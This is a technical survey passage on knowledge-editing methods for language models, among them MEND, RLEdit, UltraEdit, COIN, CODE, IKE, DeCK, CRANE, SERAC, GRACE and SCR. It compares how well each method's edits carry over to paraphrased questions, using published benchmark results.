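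The network has two blocks, and each adds a learned correction to its input. The first computes h = z + σ(s ⊙ (UVz + b) + o), where σ sets negative numbers to zero, U and V are low-rank matrices, b is a vector of constants, and s and o rescale and shift the result for each layer. The second does much the same to h. Both corrections are zero at the start of training, so MEND begins from roughly an ordinary fine-tuning step. When training started from a random point instead, edit success on a small GPT model fell from 86% to 27%.

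Each training example contains an edit, a rephrasing x′ of the edited question with its answer y′, and an unrelated input. MEND applies the edit and then adjusts the network to reduce

0.1 · (−log p̃(y′ | x′)) + KL(p ‖ p̃)

Here p and p̃ are the model's probabilities before and after the edit. The first term scores the rephrasing, which fine-tuning leaves out, so the network has to produce factors that make the edit hold under another wording. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two distributions differ on the unrelated input.

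In the two-dimensional example, suppose rephrasings tend to move the input from u = (1, 0) toward u′ = (0.6, 0.8). The network can learn to return a ũ halfway between them, about (0.89, 0.45), so that both inputs receive the same amount of the edit. With the raw gradient, the rephrasing would receive only 60% as much as the original. But if a distractor moves the input the other way, to (0.6, −0.8), the new ũ reduces its share from 60% to 20%. Training on rephrasings therefore strengthens the edit's effect on inputs that move in the directions those rephrasings cover, and can weaken it on others.

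The training examples vary the prompt in only a few ways. For zsRE, they are back-translations, which mostly keep the form of a short question. For GPT-style models, Mitchell and colleagues used Wikipedia passages and created the "rephrasing" by removing up to half of each passage from the start. Neither set contains a yes-or-no version, a distracting paragraph or a denial of the edit.

MEND's edits often hold under rephrasing but can spread to related facts. A small T5 model edited to answer "Boris Johnson" to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" gave the same answer to "Who is the UK PM?" On the larger T5-XL, MEND succeeded on 88% of edited and rephrased questions combined, against 58% for fine-tuning. However, after an edit to the president of Mexico, the small model named Andrés Manuel López Obrador as both president and vice president. Mitchell and colleagues attribute such errors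 to the randomly drawn unrelated inputs used in training being too easy to teach the network which answers an edit should leave unchanged.

### RLEdit and UltraEdit

MEND's network learns to edit one fixed set of weights, but every edit changes those weights. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced RLEdit, which keeps the mapping from gradient to edit but trains the network on whole sequences of edits. At each step, the network edits the current model, and the loss covers a rephrasing, an unrelated input, the last few edits (older ones count less) and the size of the change. Training updates the network only after the full sequence, using the sum of these losses. Li and colleagues call this reinforcement learning with the negative loss as the reward, although the training differentiates the loss directly rather than finding good edits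 by trial and error. After 8,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, RLEdit gave the new answer to 89.4% of edited questions and 87.3% of paraphrases, while MEND scored zero on both.

*UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two inputs as MEND, a hidden state h and a gradient at the position of the answer, but has no trained network. It rescales both with a running mean and standard deviation over all edits so far, turns the rescaled gradient into a desired change v, and solves a least-squares problem for the weight change. This makes it a closed-form editor. After a single edit, another question with hidden state h′ receives the fraction hᵀh′ / hᵀh of the change, the same as with a plain gradient step. The rescaling mainly keeps long sequences of edits stable. Removing it lowered the paraphrase score after 20,000 zsRE edits from 80.2% to 35.3%, averaged over three models. With it,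 Llama-3-8B-Instruct still answered 79.1% of paraphrases correctly after 2 million edits from a larger dataset.

Since RLEdit trains on rephrasings and UltraEdit does not, comparing them gives a rough idea of how much that training helps. After 20,000 zsRE edits to the same Llama model, RLEdit scored 1.7 points lower on paraphrases than on the edited questions, and UltraEdit scored 2.7 points lower. The two drops also differed by about a point on GPT-J and Mistral-7B. The editors differ in other ways, but training on rephrasings seems to help only a little on paraphrases this close to the original question. Teacher forcing also inflates the absolute scores. In their later study of surface compliance, Gu and colleagues found that removing it lowered the paraphrase score from 89.4% to 64.8% for RLEdit and from 83.1% to 49.2% for UltraEdit.

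### Facts that depend on the text before them

In practice, corrections often come as a paragraph. Fine-tuning can use the paragraph directly by training the model to predict each token from the tokens before it, as in its original training. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* that this makes the model's recall of each fact depend on the sentences that preceded it in the paragraph.

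They trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on passages from AKEW, using ordinary fine-tuning of a feed-forward module, LoRA, and AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant that gives more capacity to the matrices that matter most. The test has 975 passages, each with several questions in the order their answers appear. In one passage, the Polish activist Marek Edelman spends much of his working life in London. The questions ask who he was, then where he worked, then what he was known for.

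Recall fell steadily the later a fact appeared in the passage. Answers about the seventh and later facts had up to 56.0% less word overlap with the correct answer than answers about the first fact, and were up to 38.3% less similar to it in meaning. This held for all three training methods and both models, whether the test used questions or unfinished sentences.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether later facts are simply harder to learn by putting the original preceding text back in front of the question, making sure that it did not contain the answer. The probability of the correct answer rose almost to the level of the early facts, which suggests that the model had stored the later facts but could not retrieve them from the question alone. Some of the gain may come from clues in the text that would also help an unedited model, but such clues are unlikely to explain why the gain was largest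 for facts late in the passage.

Zhou and colleagues also derive the effect in a simplified transformer after one gradient step. The model predicts from a mixture of two tokens, a relevant one (say, "Tower") and an incidental one from an earlier sentence. The gradient step links the new answer to this mixture, so each token accounts for only part of the link. With equal attention to both tokens and one of the permitted step sizes, the new answer scores 0.8 and the original answer 0.5 when both tokens are present. Without the incidental token, the new answer's score falls to 0.57 and the original's rises to 0.71, so the model reverts to the original answer.

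The paper calls context reliance an inherent consequence of gradient training, but its proof uses a step size and a strength of the old association chosen so that the reversal happens. With a large enough step, the new answer would win in both cases. The failure does occur in the experiments, and the proof shows how it can arise.

Two obvious remedies failed. Training on each sentence separately slightly improved recall of later facts but hurt recall of early ones, perhaps because it is unclear who "he" refers to without the preceding sentences. Training on several paraphrases of the passage lowered recall at every position. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the rewriting added noise, or that the paraphrases preserved the meaning of the surrounding text and so reinforced the dependence on it. Fine-tuning on synthetic documents goes further by stating the fact in many different contexts.

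The paper's remedy, COIN, adds two terms to the loss. One penalizes the KL divergence between the model's prediction from all the preceding text and its prediction from only the last few tokens. The other protects existing knowledge by penalizing weight changes along directions that are common in Wikipedia text. COIN cut the drop in word overlap along the passage from 41.8% to 22.9%. On unfinished sentences, it raised the overall overlap score of the instruction-tuned Llama model from 51.8% to 60.2%. With the protective term alone, the score stayed at 51.8%, so the gain depends on the comparison between long and short contexts. COIN needs extra passes through the model during training, and its window of recent tokens has a fixed length even though some facts need more context than others.

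The same experiment included two editors, UnKE and AnyEdit, that store a passage as the answer to one specially written question. They can make a model recite the passage when asked that exact question. On questions about individual facts, UnKE scored 19.2% and AnyEdit 19.7%, compared with 17.6% for the unedited Llama model and 51.8% for fine-tuning.

### Training a model to imitate its own prompted answers

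A model usually handles rewordings well when the new fact is in its prompt. Some editing methods therefore train the weights to reproduce this behavior without the prompt.

Qi and colleagues' method is called Consistent In-Context Editing. In their running example, the model answers "Joe Biden" to "The president of the US is", and the edit changes this to "Donald Trump". GPT-4 first writes a sentence c stating the new fact. The model then sees c, the question q and the new answer, and continues the text. Training raises the probability of the new answer plus that continuation when c is absent. The full loss is

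L = L_FT + λ · KL(p(x | c, q) ‖ p(x | q))

where L_FT is the usual fine-tuning loss, x is the text the model produces and λ weights the imitation term. Each step takes new continuations from the partly edited model, so the target changes during training.

Qi and colleagues tested Llama-2-7b-chat on reworded questions and questions that follow from the edit, and combined the two in a single score:

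| Editor | WikiData, recent facts | zsRE | WikiData, false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 36.6% | 52.9% | 42.5% |
| FT-L | 34.7% | 43.9% | 29.4% |
| FT-M | 59.3% | 54.5% | 72.4% |
| Consistent In-Context Editing | 61.0% | 55.5% | 73.5% |

The gain over FT-M is only 1 to 2 points, and on zsRE it depends on setting λ = 1. At the four other values tested, the method scored between 50.7% and 52.1%, below FT-M. Its advantage in protecting unrelated answers was larger, at 3 to 5 points over FT-M on these datasets.

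A further experiment casts doubt on whether any of the prompt's generalization carries over to the edited model. Qi and colleagues kept the target fixed, so the edited model imitated the original model's continuations throughout training. When those continuations were generated with c in the prompt, the scores were 53.3% on zsRE and 70.1% on the false facts, compared with 53.8% and 69.9% without c. If imitation passed on the original model's skill at applying a stated fact, including the fact should have made a clear difference. When the target changed during training, including the fact raised the scores by 9.6 and 6.2 points, but mostly because training on the model's own unprompted text worked badly.

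Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, study a different weakness, in which an edited model gives the new answer and then retracts it. They tested for this with direct questions and with prompts that mention both the old and new answers and ask for more about the subject. The failure rate in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, counting failures on either kind of prompt, was 47.3% after AdaLoRA and nearly 30% after AlphaEdit.

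Li and colleagues also made an unedited Qwen model begin its reply with the new fact, and it contradicted itself 95.6% of the time. The rate fell to 6.6% when the prompt included a story explaining the change, such as a diplomatic agreement to dismantle the Eiffel Tower and rebuild it in Rome. They take the 95.6% as proof that inserting an isolated fact is inherently flawed. But the model's knowledge hadn't changed, so it was only correcting a false sentence, and the result is weak evidence about models whose weights have changed.

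Their editor, CODE, trains the model to behave as if it had read the story. The teacher is the unedited model with the story in its prompt, and the student is the same model without the story. The teacher first writes several lines of reasoning, and the student trains on the one that makes the new answer most likely. The student then writes its own replies, and training moves its prediction at each token toward the teacher's. Because the student trains on its own text, it also learns what to do when it starts drifting back to the original answer. Li and colleagues call this on-policy self-distillation.

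Without the story, CODE's self-refutation rate was between 4.4% and 11.9% in the main comparison and 1.8% at best, so resistance to naming the original answer seems to persist without the prompt. The method suits facts that could have changed, such as who holds a post, better than facts that were wrong from the start, such as a birthplace, because no event could explain a change of birthplace.

How well these edits carry over to paraphrases is less certain. CODE's main measures are self-refutation and accuracy on single and chained facts, and Qi and colleagues mainly compare their method with other weight editors. A direct test would give one model the same paraphrases twice, first with the fact in the prompt and then, after training, without it.

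## In-context editing and the facts it fails to change

In-context editing states the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The edit lasts only as long as that statement stays in the prompt, and the original answer is still in the model and competes with the new one at every question. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) describes a common template for the simplest version, which opens with "Imagine that", as in "Imagine that the Eiffel Tower is located in New York. In which city is the Eiffel Tower?"

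A bare statement has a side effect. Models tend to apply it too widely, and may move the Louvre to New York as well. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, designed IKE (in-context knowledge editing) to prevent this. Each of its worked examples, called demonstrations, states some other new fact and then shows how to complete a prompt. A short IKE prompt for the tower might read:

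> New Fact: The Colosseum is located in the city of Madrid. Prompt: The Colosseum is located in the city of Madrid.
>
> New Fact: Big Ben is located in the city of Oslo. Prompt: To hear Big Ben strike, visitors travel to Oslo.
>
> New Fact: The Brandenburg Gate is located in the city of Lima. Prompt: The Reichstag is located in the city of Berlin.
>
> New Fact: The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of New York. Prompt: To climb the Eiffel Tower, a tourist has to go to

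The Colosseum line copies its new fact, and the Big Ben line applies a new fact to a reworded prompt. The Brandenburg Gate line shows an answer that should not change, because the Reichstag has not moved. The last line contains the actual edit and is left for the model to complete.

The full version of IKE has 32 demonstrations: 4 that copy a new fact, 12 that reword it and 16 that leave an answer unchanged. They come from about 20,000 CounterFact records. A sentence encoder turns each record into a vector, and IKE picks the records closest to the new edit.

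### Why rewording matters less

Rewording can weaken a ROME edit because it changes the key. An in-context edit doesn't need to match a stored key. The model processes the fact and the question together, and attention can carry "New York" from one to the other, as in any reading-comprehension task. If the question calls the tower "the Iron Lady", the model only has to link that name to the tower.

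Other work supports this account. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) used datasets kept separate from what the models had learned in pretraining, and found that models sometimes generalize better from information in the prompt than from fine-tuning on it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) tested whether related facts change along with an edited one, and found that a simple in-context method did better than the weight editors.

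### IKE's first results

Zheng and colleagues compared IKE with weight editors on GPT-J, using 2,000 CounterFact edits. They scored the edits with CounterFact's lenient test, which compares only the probabilities of the new and original answers.

| Editor | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 99.9% | 96.4% | 11.9% |
| MEND | 90.4% | 53.4% | 57.6% |
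| ROME | 100% | 99.6% | 78.5% |
| Plain statement | 99.7% | 91.0% | 37.9% |
| IKE | 100% | 95.2% | 77.0% |

ROME's lead on paraphrases can be reconciled with the argument about keys, because CounterFact's paraphrases use the subject's ordinary name and ROME's key still largely matches. The reworded names in Yan and colleagues' experiment would have been a harder test.

The demonstrations mainly help with locality. IKE kept only 11.5% of neighbouring facts without the demonstrations that leave an answer unchanged. Removing those that reword a prompt lowered its paraphrase score to 73.8%, well below that of the plain statement. The score probably fell because most of the remaining examples showed the model keeping its old answers. IKE did better on the largest model, OPT-175B, where it scored 98.8% on paraphrases and kept 85.1% of neighbouring facts.

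Zheng and colleagues also found that the original answer lost more than half its probability in 99.3% of cases after a ROME edit, but in only 50.5% with IKE. They count the lower rate as an advantage for IKE, since a model given the name of a new president should still be able to name the previous one. The lower rate also means that the original answer often remains a strong competitor to the new one.

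### Question wording and filler text

Some rewordings can undo an in-context edit. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Qwen3-14B never gave the true capital when the prompt used a question-and-answer format, but it did so in 95.0% of cases when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", and in 71.0% when "Of course" was left out.

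These wordings are not neutral, because a sentence that opens with "Of course" right after an absurd claim reads like a correction. Fouilhé and colleagues also ran chat models without their usual chat format, so ordinary users would probably see smaller swings. Still, a high score on one style of question is weak evidence of how the same in-context edit will do on another.

Distractors had less predictable effects. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted about 128 tokens of text on plant cells between the false statement and the question. This raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93% on Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, but lowered it by 28.2 points on Qwen3-4B and by 38.8 on the 3-billion-parameter base version of Ministral-3. A passage that elaborated on the false claim raised the share on all 31 models, by a median of 19 points.

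### Facts the model knows well

A single sentence in the prompt is usually enough to change the answers of the commercial models of 2026. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, sorted 450 questions, mostly about creative works, into three equal groups by the subject's Wikipedia page views. Each prompt stated a false answer and then asked the question. In a second version, the conversation already contained the model's own earlier answer. The user then said that a new source disagreed, stated the false answer and asked again. The table gives the share of replies that adopted the false answer, for the least and most viewed subjects.

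| Model | Statement first, obscure | Statement first, famous | After the model's answer, obscure | After the model's answer, famous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

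Llama was the only model that often kept its original answer when the statement came first, and it did so mostly on famous subjects. Most of its refusals concerned facts it had answered correctly without any statement, though a few concerned impossible claims, such as an Assyrian king being the father of the American senator Rand Paul.

An edit is much less reliable when it arrives after the model has answered. Part of the drop may come from the phrase about a disagreeing source, which points out the conflict, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier answer. Unlike Ma and colleagues' tests of IKE, though, it doesn't cast doubt on the new fact. A plain instruction helps. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer only from the supplied text, all five adopted the false answer almost every time.

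How often a fact changes may also affect whether an in-context edit works. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that text in the prompt is less likely to update facts that change regularly than facts that never change. The facts that change are the ones that most need editing. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when using Wikidata edits to measure how often facts change, but the questions mostly concerned stable facts, such as who directed a film.

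### Stubborn knowledge

Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge*, call a fact stubborn when an in-context edit makes the new answer much more probable but still not the most probable. To find such facts, they edited the same fact repeatedly with IKE, asked a different question each time, and counted the failures. For each model, they built one test set of cases where IKE failed more than 33% of the time and another where it failed more than 67%. The questions come from MQuAKE, a dataset in which each answer depends on a chain of facts.

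In one failed edit, the prompt given to Llama-2-7B-chat stated that the official language of France is English. The question asked for the official language of Marcellin Champagnat's country, which is France. The edit raised the score for "English" by almost 5 points, but "French" remained ahead by about half a point.

Their remedy, DeCK, runs the model twice at each token, once with the new fact in the prompt and once without it. It then scores each candidate token x as

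log p_with(x) − γ · log p_without(x)

where γ is 0.2. A token loses points if the model would have predicted it anyway, so the contrast favours tokens that the new fact made more likely. The calculation below applies it to the French example. It uses logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. Within each run, they differ from log-probabilities by the same amount for every token, so the difference between two tokens is unaffected.

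| Token | Logit without the fact | Logit with the fact | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 19.266 | 17.578 | 17.578 − 0.2 × 19.266 = 13.725 |
| English | 12.211 | 17.062 | 17.062 − 0.2 × 12.211 = 14.620 |

"English" now leads by 0.895. The contrast doesn't correct every case, though. In another example, the prompt placed London in Australia, but "Europe" still led by 4.636 points. "Europe" had led by 13.657 before the edit, so the contrast recovers only 0.2 × 13.657 = 2.731 points. DeCK also discards any token with less than 1% of the top token's probability, and "Australia" has 0.97%. To avoid discarding such tokens, DeCK first raises the scores of tokens that resemble words in the edit.

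A larger γ would correct more of these cases but cause other errors, because it penalizes every word to which the unedited model assigns high probability, including correct ones. With γ at 0.5, accuracy on the full MQuAKE-3K set fell from 91.3% to 80.2% on Llama-2-7B-chat. On the 13-billion-parameter version, it fell from 84.6% to 48.5%, below the 63.8% that IKE reached without contrast.

On the stubborn sets, with γ at 0.2, the accuracy was:

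| Model | IKE's earlier failure rate | ROME | IKE | IKE with DeCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | over 33% | 17.7% | 56.4% | 72.3% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | over 67% | 19.3% | 37.8% | 55.9% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | over 33% | 42.5% | 38.9% | 70.1% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | over 67% | 40.2% | 29.4% | 48.5% |

IKE therefore failed on between 44% and 71% of these questions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to IKE, since Bi and colleagues chose the questions based on IKE's failures, and any method that makes different mistakes would look better on them. That may be why ROME beats IKE on the larger model.

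The full MQuAKE-3K set avoids this problem, and DeCK's gains there are still large. DeCK raised IKE's accuracy from 85.4% to 91.3% on Llama-2-7B-chat, from 63.8% to 84.6% on the 13B version, from 31.6% to 54.7% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 34.1% to 46.7% on Mistral-7B-Instruct. In these runs, IKE had only the relevant edits to choose from. When it had to find them among all the edits in the dataset, DeCK raised its accuracy on Llama-2-7B-chat only from 20.7% to 22.4%. DeCK also takes about 1.6 times as long as ordinary decoding.

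Size alone evidently doesn't determine how easily in-context edits change a model's answers. Bi and colleagues suggest that knowledge in larger and better-trained models is harder to override, and Fouilhé and colleagues also found that larger models tended to favour memorized answers, though with big differences between model families. But Zheng and colleagues found that IKE worked better on larger models, and the much newer commercial models in Jeripity Venkata's test nearly always accepted a false statement that came first.

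Some failures on MQuAKE also come from the reasoning between steps. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) found that a contradicting fact can divert a model from a chain of steps it would otherwise complete. In their tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 57.8% accuracy when the steps were planned with blanks for the facts before any were filled in, compared with 36.0% with EditCoT, an earlier in-context method.

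### When an image contradicts the new fact

In the tests above, the new fact conflicts with what the model remembers. With models that take images, the prompt can also contain evidence against the edit. In *CRANE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited what such models say a picture shows. In one case, the picture showed the central library of UNAM, a university in Mexico City, and the edit labelled it Brasenose College, Oxford. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering identified the library, rejected the edit and gave the original answer.

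Their benchmark has 1,623 cases where the image is compatible with the edit and 1,070 where it contradicts it, as when a film poster shows the original title. An edit counts as successful if the answer matches the new fact and a judge model finds that the reasoning relies on it. The table gives success rates when the question came with a different photograph of the same subject. Each arrow goes from the rate for compatible images to the rate for contradicting ones.

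| Model | IKE | Fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 99.7% → 92.3% | 98.6% → 91.8% | 90.3% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 23.7% → 6.1% | 79.8% → 45.3% | 92.4% → 86.9% |
| Vision-R1 | 57.2% → 10.8% | 68.7% → 22.4% | 73.4% → 43.2% |

On Qwen2.5-VL, IKE kept only about a quarter of its successes when the image contradicted the edit, while fine-tuning kept more than half and LoRA nearly all. Huang, Wang and colleagues attribute these losses to the models' ability to reason against the edit. Vision-R1 fits this explanation, since it typically describes the image in its written reasoning, notes the contradiction and then answers according to the image. But Qwen2.5-VL has no such built-in reasoning, and IKE did worst on it. IKE also failed on three quarters of the compatible images with Qwen2.5-VL, so contradiction can't account for much of its poor performance on that model.

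After weight edits by fine-tuning or LoRA, Vision-R1 never produced its reasoning in the required format, whereas with IKE it did so 85.5% of the time. It is therefore unclear how the judge decided whether the reasoning relied on the edit, which makes the Vision-R1 comparison less certain than the others.

Whether a model should follow the image over the edit depends on the use. A model that reads "Apollo 13" on a poster and does not call the film *Primary Colors* has failed to apply the edit, although it has read the poster correctly. CRANE trains Qwen2.5-VL to mention what the image shows but still follow the edit, which raised success on images that contradict the edit to 96.9%. However, an irrelevant edit influenced the trained model on 31.9% of unrelated images, about twice the rate for IKE on the same base model. CRANE also retrieves its edits from an external store, and a model trained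 to favor the store over the image would follow incorrect entries too.

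## Retrieval and memory editors and the questions they miss

In-context editing would require putting every correction in every prompt, which can't be done with thousands of corrections. Retrieval and memory editors apply a stored edit only when a question seems to concern it. If the editor doesn't match "Where would I find the Eiffel Tower?" to the edit about the tower's location, the model gives its original answer, Paris.

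### SERAC's scope classifier

SERAC consists of a list of edits in text form, a scope classifier and a small helper model. For each stored edit z, the classifier estimates the probability g(z, x) that a question x falls within the edit's scope. If the most probable edit, z∗, has a probability of at least 0.5, the helper model answers from x and z∗. Otherwise the unedited model answers from x alone.

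In their 2022 paper on SERAC, Mitchell and colleagues tried two kinds of classifier. The faster kind turns the edit and the question into separate vectors and sets ln g to minus the squared distance between them, so a question is in scope when the squared distance is at most ln 2, or about 0.69. The slower kind reads the edit and the question together, and it raised SERAC's success rate on a set of hard questions from 92.1% to 98.3%.

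The classifier learns from example edits, each paired with questions inside and outside its scope. The helper model learns separately to answer questions correctly using an edit. This training lets the helper model answer "false" to "True or false: the Eiffel Tower is in Paris", although the word "false" doesn't appear in the edit. But SERAC needs suitable training examples, and its classifier can still mistake out-of-scope questions for in-scope ones when they share a subject with the edit. That would explain SERAC's poor locality on such questions.

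### GRACE's distance threshold

GRACE adds a lookup table to one layer of the model. Each entry has a key kᵢ, a value vᵢ and a radius εᵢ. The key is the hidden state that entered the layer when the model read the edited question. The value is a vector that GRACE finds by gradient descent, so that the model gives the new answer when this vector replaces the layer's output. For a new question with hidden state h, GRACE finds the nearest key kᵢ and sets the layer's output to

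vᵢ if ‖h − kᵢ‖ < εᵢ, and f(h) otherwise

where f is the unedited layer.

In GPT-style models, GRACE makes this replacement at the prompt's final token. Unlike ROME's key, the hidden state at that token depends on the whole prompt, so any rewording changes it.

One zsRE edit makes the moth family Noctuidae the answer to "Which family does Epaspidoceras belong to?", and its paraphrase is "What family are Epaspidoceras?" Suppose, using invented numbers, that hidden states had only two dimensions, with the edited question at (2, 1), a radius of 1 and the paraphrase at (4, 2.5). The distance between the two questions is √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5, so the paraphrase falls outside the radius and the model gives its unedited answer. A radius of 3 would include the paraphrase, but it would also include a question about the taxonomic rank of Epaspidoceras at (0, 2), which is only 2.2 away. The model would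 then answer "Noctuidae" to that question too.

He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, measured the distances between edited questions and their paraphrases on zsRE and found that GRACE's usual radius was too small to cover the paraphrases. Widening it from 1 to 15 improved generalization only marginally. They conclude that questions with the same meaning don't lie close together when each is represented by the hidden state of a single token.

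The radii also change as edits accumulate. When a new edit lands near an existing key and has the same answer, GRACE widens that key's radius. If the answers differ, it adds a new key and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys. Two edits with different answers 0.8 apart would each get a radius of 0.4. A paraphrase 0.6 from its key would then fall outside the radius, although the original radius of 1 covered it. A new edit can stop an older one from covering some of its paraphrases even though no weights change.

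*Aging with GRACE* reported better generalization, but on an easier test. It divided the rephrasings of each zsRE question into two groups, used one group as edits to a small T5 model and tested on the other. Scores on the held-out rephrasings rose as editing went on, so GRACE often had several wordings of a fact in its table before it was tested on another, whereas He and colleagues gave it only one.

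### Selective Contextual Reasoning

Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), a method from He and colleagues, stores new facts as sentences and needs no training. For each question, a separate retrieval model, Contriever, picks the few stored facts most similar to it. The language model receives these facts with the question and must return the one that best matches what the question asks, or reply "no relevant fact". If it returns a fact, a second prompt gives it that fact as an "Updated Fact" to answer from. Otherwise, the model gets only the question.

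The relevance check is there because similarity alone can't distinguish a question about the tower's location from one about its height. He et al. found that questions about another attribute of an edited subject were highly similar to the stored facts, so a simple similarity threshold would accept many of them as relevant.

### Finding the edit and following it

With any of these editors, the right edit has to be found and the model then has to give the new answer. Over a set of questions within the edits' scope,

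success = P(found) × P(new answer if found) + P(not found) × P(new answer if not found)

When the edits are false, the last term is close to zero, because an unedited model seldom gives the new answer by chance.

An editor's overall score doesn't show whether it would gain more from finding more edits or from following more of those it finds. In an invented example, two editors are each tested on 100 paraphrases. Editor A finds the edit for 60 of them and follows it in 95% of those cases, while Editor B finds it for 95 and follows it in 60%, so both give 57 correct answers. If A followed every edit it found, its total would rise only to 60, but if it found 90 edits, its total would rise to 85.5 on average. B would reach only 60 on average by finding every edit, but 85.5 by following 90% of the edits it already finds.

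Mitchell and colleagues measured SERAC's two steps separately. On easy questions, the classifier found 98.5% of the edits and the helper model answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. On harder ones, such as true-or-false versions, the figures were 85.5% and 98.7%. If errors in the two steps are independent, SERAC answers 84.4% of the harder questions correctly, and nearly all of its errors come from the classifier failing to find the edit.

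In a fact-checking test, the classifier made the opposite error, wrongly placing 29.4% of closely related statements within an edit's scope. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that separate vectors for the edit and the statement rarely capture small differences, such as 105,000 deaths versus 111,000.

A model can also fail to use an edit after it has been retrieved. When Mitchell and colleagues kept the classifier but had the unedited T5 model read the retrieved edit, success on ordinary rewordings fell from 98.6% to 48.7%. Since the classifier was the same, T5 must have failed to use about half of the edits it received. It had learned to answer questions without any supporting text. Jeripity Venkata's results show that newer chat models follow a stated fact far more often, so retrieval is now the more likely point of failure.

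SCR's results fit this. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, varied how many facts the retriever passes to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With 100 facts in the store, SCR correctly answered 80% of questions about the edited facts when the retriever passed one fact and 97% when it passed five. With 1,000 facts, the figures were 76% and 91%. Extra facts are unlikely to make the right one easier to follow, so the gain probably comes from finding the right fact more often. Either the retriever had ranked the right fact below first place, or the model had rejected it when shown it alone but would have picked it from a list.

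### How SCR compares with weight and memory editors

He et al. compared SCR with ten other editors on Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They used two datasets: zsRE, with 1,301 edits, and a set of 839 false facts about popular subjects drawn from Wikidata. For each dataset, they made all the edits one after another and then tested the model. The models wrote freely, and a response counted as correct if the expected answer appeared in its first 30 tokens.

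Ren and colleagues extended the comparison at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They added two larger models, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B), and a dataset of events. They used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge whether each answer agreed in meaning with the target, instead of matching words. The judge agreed with human checkers on 96% of 250 sampled answers.

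The table gives the DeepSeek model's results on zsRE. Before any editing, the model gave the new answer to 3% of the questions of each kind.

| Editor | Edited questions, one edit | Paraphrases, one edit | Edited questions, sequential edits | Paraphrases, sequential edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 36% | 42% | 1% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 43% | 24% | 46% | 35% |
| MEND | 36% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| AdaLoRA | 18% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
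| GRACE | 31% | 3% | 38% | 3% |
| SCR | 85% | 84% | 90% | 90% |

GRACE did no better on paraphrases than the unedited model, so it must have matched almost none of them to their edits. It scored only 38% on the edited questions themselves, but for a different reason. A question repeated word for word produces the same hidden state as it did during editing, so GRACE should retrieve the edit every time. The model must have failed to produce the edited answer even with the edit retrieved.

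Written reasoning may be part of the cause. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, an edit made Dagobert the father of Eteocles. The edited model began its reasoning with "Dagobert?", then wrote "Wait, no" and settled on Clovis I. GRACE acts only at the end of the prompt, whereas SCR keeps the edited fact in the context while the model reasons.

GRACE's measured accuracy depends heavily on the scoring rule. On Llama-3.1, its accuracy on edited zsRE questions was 97.4% in the 2025 paper and 60.3% in the 2026 paper, while SCR's rose from 78.9% to 84.4%. The 2025 rule accepts an output that names the new answer and then contradicts it, which the 2026 paper's judge would probably mark wrong. GRACE scored below 4% on paraphrases under both rules.

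SCR's lead over AlphaEdit also depends on the test. In 2025 tests on Llama-3.1, the two were almost level on zsRE, where SCR scored 78.9% on edited questions and 66.6% on paraphrases, and AlphaEdit scored 77.3% and 65.2%. The gap was much larger on paraphrases of the Wikidata facts, where SCR scored 83.6% and AlphaEdit 42.4%. On zsRE questions that follow from the edit or use another name for the subject, SCR scored 41.3% and AlphaEdit 13.7%.

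Several limitations weaken the comparison somewhat. Ren and colleagues call SCR a reference baseline, but three of them also wrote the paper that introduced it. The scores on the DeepSeek model are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 test questions, too few for gaps of a few points to mean much. AlphaEdit depends heavily on its settings. Raising one regularization coefficient from 1 to 10 lifted its score on Llama-3.1 after all the zsRE edits from 37.2% to 66.7%, although it scored poorly on Llama-2 and Mistral with either value. Neither paper tests RLEdit or UltraEdit, which were built for long sequences of edits. In the event test, SCR received the original description of each event, while the weight editors received triples that GPT-4o had extracted from it.

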